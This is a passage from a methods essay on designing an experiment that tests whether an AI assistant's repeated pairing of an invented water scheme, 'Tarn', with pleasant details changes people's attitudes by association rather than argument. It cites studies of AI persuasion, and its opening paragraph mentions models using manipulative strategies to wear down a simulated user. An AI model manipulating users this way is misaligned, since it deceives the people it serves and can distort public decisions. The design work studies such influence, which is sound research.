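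A slant has the same effect on the resident wherever it comes from, but its source affects who can fix it and how useful a test of the model is. In CogManip, changing the hidden instructions altered which manipulative strategies DeepSeek-V3.2 used, but barely changed GPT-5.4's ability to wear down the simulated user. A developer's evaluation before release can't cover every instruction an operator might later add. Operators can also change their instructions without changing the model's name, so an audit in June may not describe the assistant residents use when the consultation on Tarn opens in September.

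## Designing a test that separates association from argument

An audit can show that an assistant keeps mentioning Tarn beside sunshine and fresh bread, but only an experiment on people can show whether this changes anyone's attitude. To separate association from argument, the researcher has to vary the assistant's arguments about Tarn independently of what it mentions alongside Tarn, and keep everything else the same.

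### Four versions of one conversation

Suppose a researcher recruits people who have never heard of the town and asks them to plan a weekend there with an assistant. The assistant gives everyone the same explanation of Tarn's prices once, then mentions Tarn by name in ten replies.

A computer randomly assigns each person to one of four versions. In two, the assistant adds the argument about leaks, and in the other two it adds an equally long passage about the council's opening hours. Within each pair, one version mentions Tarn beside pleasant details, such as fresh bread and a brass band, and the other beside unpleasant ones, such as a wasps' nest and a smelly bus shelter. Afterwards everyone rates Tarn from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

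| | Pleasant pairing | Unpleasant pairing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Argument | 61 | 59 | 2 |

The gap in the top row measures the effect of pairing alone, because those two groups read the same facts and neither read an argument. With a standard deviation of 20, the gap is a d of 0.2. Averaging the gaps in the two rows would give a more precise estimate of 3 points, but it would include any effect the pleasant details had on how people read the argument.

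The interaction is the difference between the gaps, here 2 − 4 = −2. A negative interaction suggests that pairing matters less once people have an argument to consider, but it could also occur because ratings near the top of the scale cannot rise much further. A positive interaction would suggest that pleasant surroundings make people judge the argument more favorably. The association would then be working partly through the argument, so it would be hard to say which of the two changed someone's mind.

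The table also can't show how much of the 4 points came from the pleasant details and how much from the unpleasant ones. That would take a third column, with details that people find neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

The texts need careful writing so that the details meant to work by association don't also give reasons for or against the scheme. A dried-up lake would be a poor choice of unpleasant detail because it suggests a water shortage, which is a reason to support Tarn. Even the original lakeside message has this fault, since a "Tarn week" with music might suggest that the scheme is popular. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) used a language model to add emotion to arguments, either by changing only the wording or by adding a single sentence. Adding a sentence is safer here because replacing a word inside an argument can change its meaning.

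Every version should also have the same number of turns. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), which studied models rather than people, presented the same facts in one message, over several neutral turns, and over the same number of distressed turns. Comparing the last two separated the effect of emotion from that of length. If the assistant in the Tarn study wrote its own replies, their length and content would vary, so the software should insert prewritten sentences wherever Tarn comes up.

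### Checking what readers now believe

Random assignment ensures that the texts caused any difference in ratings, but the texts may differ in more than tone. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) found in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that a small change of wording can alter many beliefs at once. They asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons, describing it to some as a democracy and to others as a non-democracy. With the most basic description, the two groups held different beliefs about all ten background features measured. People who read "democracy" were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Any of these beliefs could therefore have caused a difference in support for an attack.

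Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms didn't help. Stating the background facts helped with those facts and closely related ones, but not with others. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a fragile democracy stayed democratic. An assassin shot the president, and the army took over only if the president died.

The Tarn study already uses the second remedy by giving everyone the same description. To use the third, the researcher could tell participants that the assistant picks its local details at random from a noticeboard. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to treat fresh bread as a sign that Tarn is a good scheme. But the explanation might draw attention to the pairing, and participants might misinterpret it. In a study of subsidised childcare, Dafoe and colleagues described places as allocated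 by lottery, but the winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the employer. Perhaps the winners assumed there were more places. It would be sensible to give the explanation to a random half of the participants and compare the results.

The researcher can check for information equivalence by asking readers what they now believe. The most useful questions are about things that a warm tone might suggest and that would affect someone's opinion of Tarn. They should also be things that liking Tarn would not itself change, which is why Dafoe and colleagues asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. Here, the researcher could ask how much water the town lost to leaks last year and how many households in ten use more than 300 litres a day. The researcher should also ask whether the people who run the assistant want Tarn to go ahead, because that is the most obvious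 inference from ten flattering mentions.

If the two groups give nearly the same answers, beliefs about these matters are unlikely to explain the gap in ratings. Different answers are harder to interpret. Readers of the pleasant version might guess that fewer households would pay more than the other group does, either because the text implied it or because they had come to like Tarn and guessed generously.

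### Why statistical mediation is not a substitute

Even when researchers have measured beliefs, mediation analysis may not reliably separate the two routes. It estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as a belief, and treats the rest as direct. But the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so people who hold different beliefs may also differ in other ways.

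Suppose 400 people each read one of the two versions without an argument, and half the readers of each version trust the council. Those who trust it rate Tarn at 60 and the others rate it at 40, whichever version they read.

| Version | Readers | Think few households would pay more? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 100 who trust the council | Yes | 60 |
| Pleasant | 100 who don't | Yes | 40 |
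| Unpleasant | 100 who trust the council | Yes | 60 |
| Unpleasant | 100 who don't | No | 40 |

Ratings average 50 after both versions, so the pairing had no effect on attitudes. The belief had no effect either. But among people who think few households would pay more, the average is 50 after the pleasant version and 60 after the unpleasant one. A mediation analysis that left out trust would give estimates that the pleasant details raised ratings by 10 points through beliefs and lowered them by 10 points directly. Both estimates would be wrong, even with a larger sample.

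Dafoe and colleagues point out that mediation analysis usually needs assumptions that are at least as strong as information equivalence and harder to check. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) offer an alternative, in which the researcher controls who receives the relevant information. The researcher could tell a random half of each group that one household in five would pay more. If pairing changed ratings just as much among people who were told this as among those who weren't, it would be very unlikely to work through their guesses about the number. This design also relies on an assumption, that the figure doesn't affect other beliefs, for instance by making the council seem unusually honest.

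### Participants who guess the purpose

Planning a weekend serves as the cover story. The researcher can add to the disguise by asking about Tarn among ten local matters in what looks like a separate survey. But participants may still see through it, and may not admit it if they do. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, describe a 2008 study in which Austin Lee Nichols and Jon Maner told participants the hypothesis at the start. In interviews afterwards, not one participant admitted knowing it. They add that a demand effect needn't be faked. Someone who senses that she is supposed to like Tarn may come to like it by imagining the sunshine.

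A researcher can instead provoke demand effects deliberately to see how large they could be. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2019), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks from economics. In the weak version, some participants were told that the researchers expected people to do more of something than they normally would, and others were told that the researchers expected less. The two groups' behaviour differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. In the strong version, participants were told they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or by doing less, and the difference was 0.6 standard deviations.

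If the hints in an ordinary study are weaker than these instructions, the undistorted answer should lie between the two results. In the Tarn study, 0.13 standard deviations is 2.6 points. Suppose the weak instructions moved the pleasant group between 52.7 and 55.3, and the unpleasant group between 48.7 and 51.3. The true gap would then be:

at least 52.7 − 51.3 = 1.4 points

at most 55.3 − 48.7 = 6.6 points

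The 4-point effect passes because its whole range is above zero. A 2-point effect would not, since its range would run from −0.6 to 4.6. The strong instructions would widen the 4-point effect's range to between −8 and 16, which is too wide to be useful. These ranges leave out sampling error, which widens them further. To reduce the number of participants needed, de Quidt and colleagues suggest asking the same people again at the end of the study, this time with the instruction.

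Several studies suggest that demand effects are rarely serious. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, found that even paying people to respond as the researchers expected didn't consistently produce them. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, could not eliminate or reverse four classic findings about behaviour, even with strong instructions. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough.

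This is less reassuring when the effect being measured is small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results and found that openly hinting at the hypothesis shifted responses by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about as much as the pairing effect in the example. A new study could plausibly find anything from −0.46 to 0.89. People may also resist demand only because they aren't paying attention. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative panel, attentive participants responded more strongly to the demand instructions, and they are also the most likely to notice a pairing.

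### Choosing the main outcome

The researcher should name one main outcome in advance, rather than measure several and report whichever one changed. For a study of attitudes, this should be the 0 to 100 rating of Tarn, taken before any questions about beliefs or about what participants noticed.

The second outcome should be behavioural, such as whether people respond to the consultation and which side they take, because an attitude rating can't substitute for a measure of behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model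 and approach in the first experiment, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.05.

With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. Instructing the models to give facts about the issue changed attitudes more than other approaches did, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. A study that measured only signatures might therefore underestimate how much the leak argument changes people's opinions.

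Demand effects can influence behaviour too. De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded about equally to the researchers' instructions whether their choices were hypothetical or involved real money. Yes-or-no outcomes also need larger samples than ratings. If an effect of d = 0.2 raised support from 50% to 58%, detecting the rise would take roughly 600 people per group, compared with 393 for the rating.

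An Implicit Association Test could come last as a second check, because its errors have different causes from errors in the ratings, but it is too unreliable to overrule the ratings.

### How many people the study needs

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each of two equal groups is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

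Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, so follow-ups need much larger samples if the effect fades. The table shows the sample needed if half the effect has faded by the second test and a quarter of the participants don't come back.

| Effect at first (d) | People per group | Effect at follow-up | People per group at follow-up | People per group to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
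| 0.52 | 59 | 0.26 | 233 | 311 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,094 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,374 |

The first row uses the average effect from Hofmann and colleagues' meta-analysis, which probably overstates what a chatbot's small talk would do. Planning for a d of 0.2 or less seems wiser. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) used a similar design with four groups of 60. It varied an AI adviser's style and the framing of its arguments while holding its recommendation and evidence constant. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a d of 0.2 only about one time in five.

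The main comparison in the Tarn study uses the two groups that read no argument, so detecting a d of 0.2 takes 393 people per cell, or 1,572 in all. Interactions are much harder to detect because they combine the errors of four averages. Detecting an interaction of 4 points would take about 785 people per cell, and detecting the 2-point interaction in the example would take about 3,140 per cell. A researcher who can't recruit that many should treat the interaction as exploratory.

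Rating Tarn before the conversation as well as after would reduce the number of participants needed. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the required sample roughly in half. But people who have only just heard of Tarn have little opinion to measure, and asking twice hints at the study's purpose. Corneille and Lush quote Martin Orne, who introduced the idea of demand effects, as saying that "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". Scott Clifford and colleagues nevertheless recommended asking twice whenever possible, after finding little sign of distortion. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that their evidence came from six experiments with people who were used to taking surveys. For an invented scheme like Tarn, a single rating is safer.

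### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If the result isn't statistically significant, an equivalence test can show whether the effect is negligible or the study was too small to tell. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say a d of 0.1 in either direction, then tests whether the effect is reliably above −0.1 and reliably below 0.1. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits.

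Suppose the study finds a d of 0.03. With 393 people per group, the 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.15. The effect isn't significant, but it could still be larger than 0.1, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,713 people per group, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.09, and the researcher could conclude that any effect of this conversation was probably too small to matter. She would need a sample that large to have an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion if the true effect were zero.

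Researchers have to judge which effects matter, because the statistics don't determine this. A limit of 0.1 may be reasonable for a single conversation, but it is too generous if small effects add up over months of use. Researchers should set the limit before seeing the data, because afterwards they can always choose one wide enough to contain the interval.

### Telling participants about the pairing

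A participant persuaded by the leak argument should still have a reason to support Tarn after learning how the assistant worked, while one swayed only by the fresh bread should not. After participants rate Tarn, the researcher can therefore tell a random half of them that the assistant was set up to mention Tarn beside pleasant or unpleasant things regardless of Tarn's merits. The other half read an unrelated message, and everyone rates Tarn again.

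A fall in ratings after disclosure wouldn't be enough to identify association, because warnings also weaken the effect of arguments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with models that tried to change their views. Before the conversation, some read that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the first of the two experiments, the models used either facts or emotional appeals, and the warning's effect did not differ significantly between them. Also telling people which side the model would take had no detectable additional effect.

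Orchinik and Rand warned people beforehand, which may have changed how they read the replies. People who are told afterwards have to undo an impression they already have, and the results so far suggest that this is harder. Telling people afterwards about a biased writing assistant didn't help, and learning which books were sponsored changed few people's minds in Salvi and colleagues' study.

The Tarn study should therefore compare disclosure about the pairing with an equally frank message about the argument, such as "The assistant was set up to give you only the case in favour." If people give up most of the change that came from the pairing but keep most of the change that came from the argument, they evidently consider only the argument a good basis for their opinion. The comparison needs more than 393 people per group, because at that size the 95% interval around a 4-point effect runs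 from about 1 to 7 points, and an estimate of the share of the effect that remained after disclosure would be very rough.

Disclosure also gives participants a strong hint about what the researcher expects. To measure its effect, she could have another group talk to an assistant that mentions Tarn only in plain sentences, then tell them truthfully that other versions used pleasant details to make people like Tarn. If their ratings fall by 2 points, they are correcting for an influence they never experienced. If ratings fall by 3 points among people who did read the pleasant details, only about 1 point of that would be real correction.

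An attitude that survives disclosure may rest on reasons. But people may also have thought of those reasons after forming the attitude, or they may be unable to stop liking something they know they have no reason to like. Disclosure therefore tests whether people stand by their attitude, not how they acquired it.

### What each result would mean

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
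|---|---|---|
| Pairing changes ratings without an argument, and beliefs match | Associative influence in this conversation | Whether people noticed it, and whether it lasts |
| Pairing changes both ratings and beliefs about Tarn | The presentation matters | Whether beliefs changed the attitude or the reverse |
| Pairing changes ratings only when there is an argument | Pleasant details affect how people take the argument | Whether they judge it more kindly or just remember it better |
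| The argument changes ratings, and pairing passes the equivalence test | In one session, the argument matters and pairing barely does | Whether pairing builds up over many sessions |
| Neither has a clear effect | Very little | Whether people read the replies, and whether the sample was too small |
| Disclosure removes the effect of pairing but not of the argument | People don't stand by the change that pairing caused | Whether the change was automatic |

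The result in the first row would be the strongest evidence the study could give for associative influence, provided the effect also persists under the demand instructions. It still wouldn't prove that the influence bypassed thought, because people might have concluded that Tarn "goes with good things", and the questions about leaks and bills wouldn't detect that.

### Objections to the design

Tarn is invented, so participants have no water bill at stake and no existing attitudes towards it, which would be harder to change. An invented scheme is still the right place to start, because participants can't bring in outside knowledge that differs between versions. But it has no existing supporters, so the test may miss an important kind of influence, which is getting people who already agree to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who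 didn't already support a petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. If pairing works on Tarn, the next study should use a real proposal that people already disagree about.

A single conversation is also weak evidence about the effects of an assistant that someone uses every day. The researcher could run the same four versions over 20 sessions, with a few ratings spread across the month to show whether the effect grows or levels off. This would cost far more, and more participants would drop out. It would still be reasonable even if the one-session study found no effect, because small effects may build up.

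Using language models to simulate users would make the study cheaper. The models could help check the texts, for example by reporting what each version implies about leaks or bills, but they can't replace the participants, because the study is about whether people's attitudes change. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about manipulation, which succeeds only if a human changes their view. A model trained on text about evaluative conditioning might also produce the textbook result without being influenced, much as Kellaris and Cox's students predicted the effect of music they never heard.

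The hardest objection is ethical, because the study tries to change people's attitudes without giving them reasons and hides its purpose. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause real harm in such experiments, so they kept the stakes low and ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. The Tarn study can do the same, and because its scheme is invented, any attitude that remains will be about something that doesn't exist. Everyone should get the full explanation at the end, including those who read the unrelated message during the disclosure test.

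An explanation may not undo the change in attitude, which is a good reason to try the disclosure test on a small group first. If liking for Tarn clearly persists after the researcher explains frankly how she produced it, she shouldn't repeat the experiment with a real policy until she has found a better way to reverse the effect. She should also never run it on residents during a live consultation, because a shift of a few points across a town could change the outcome before anyone explained the study to them.
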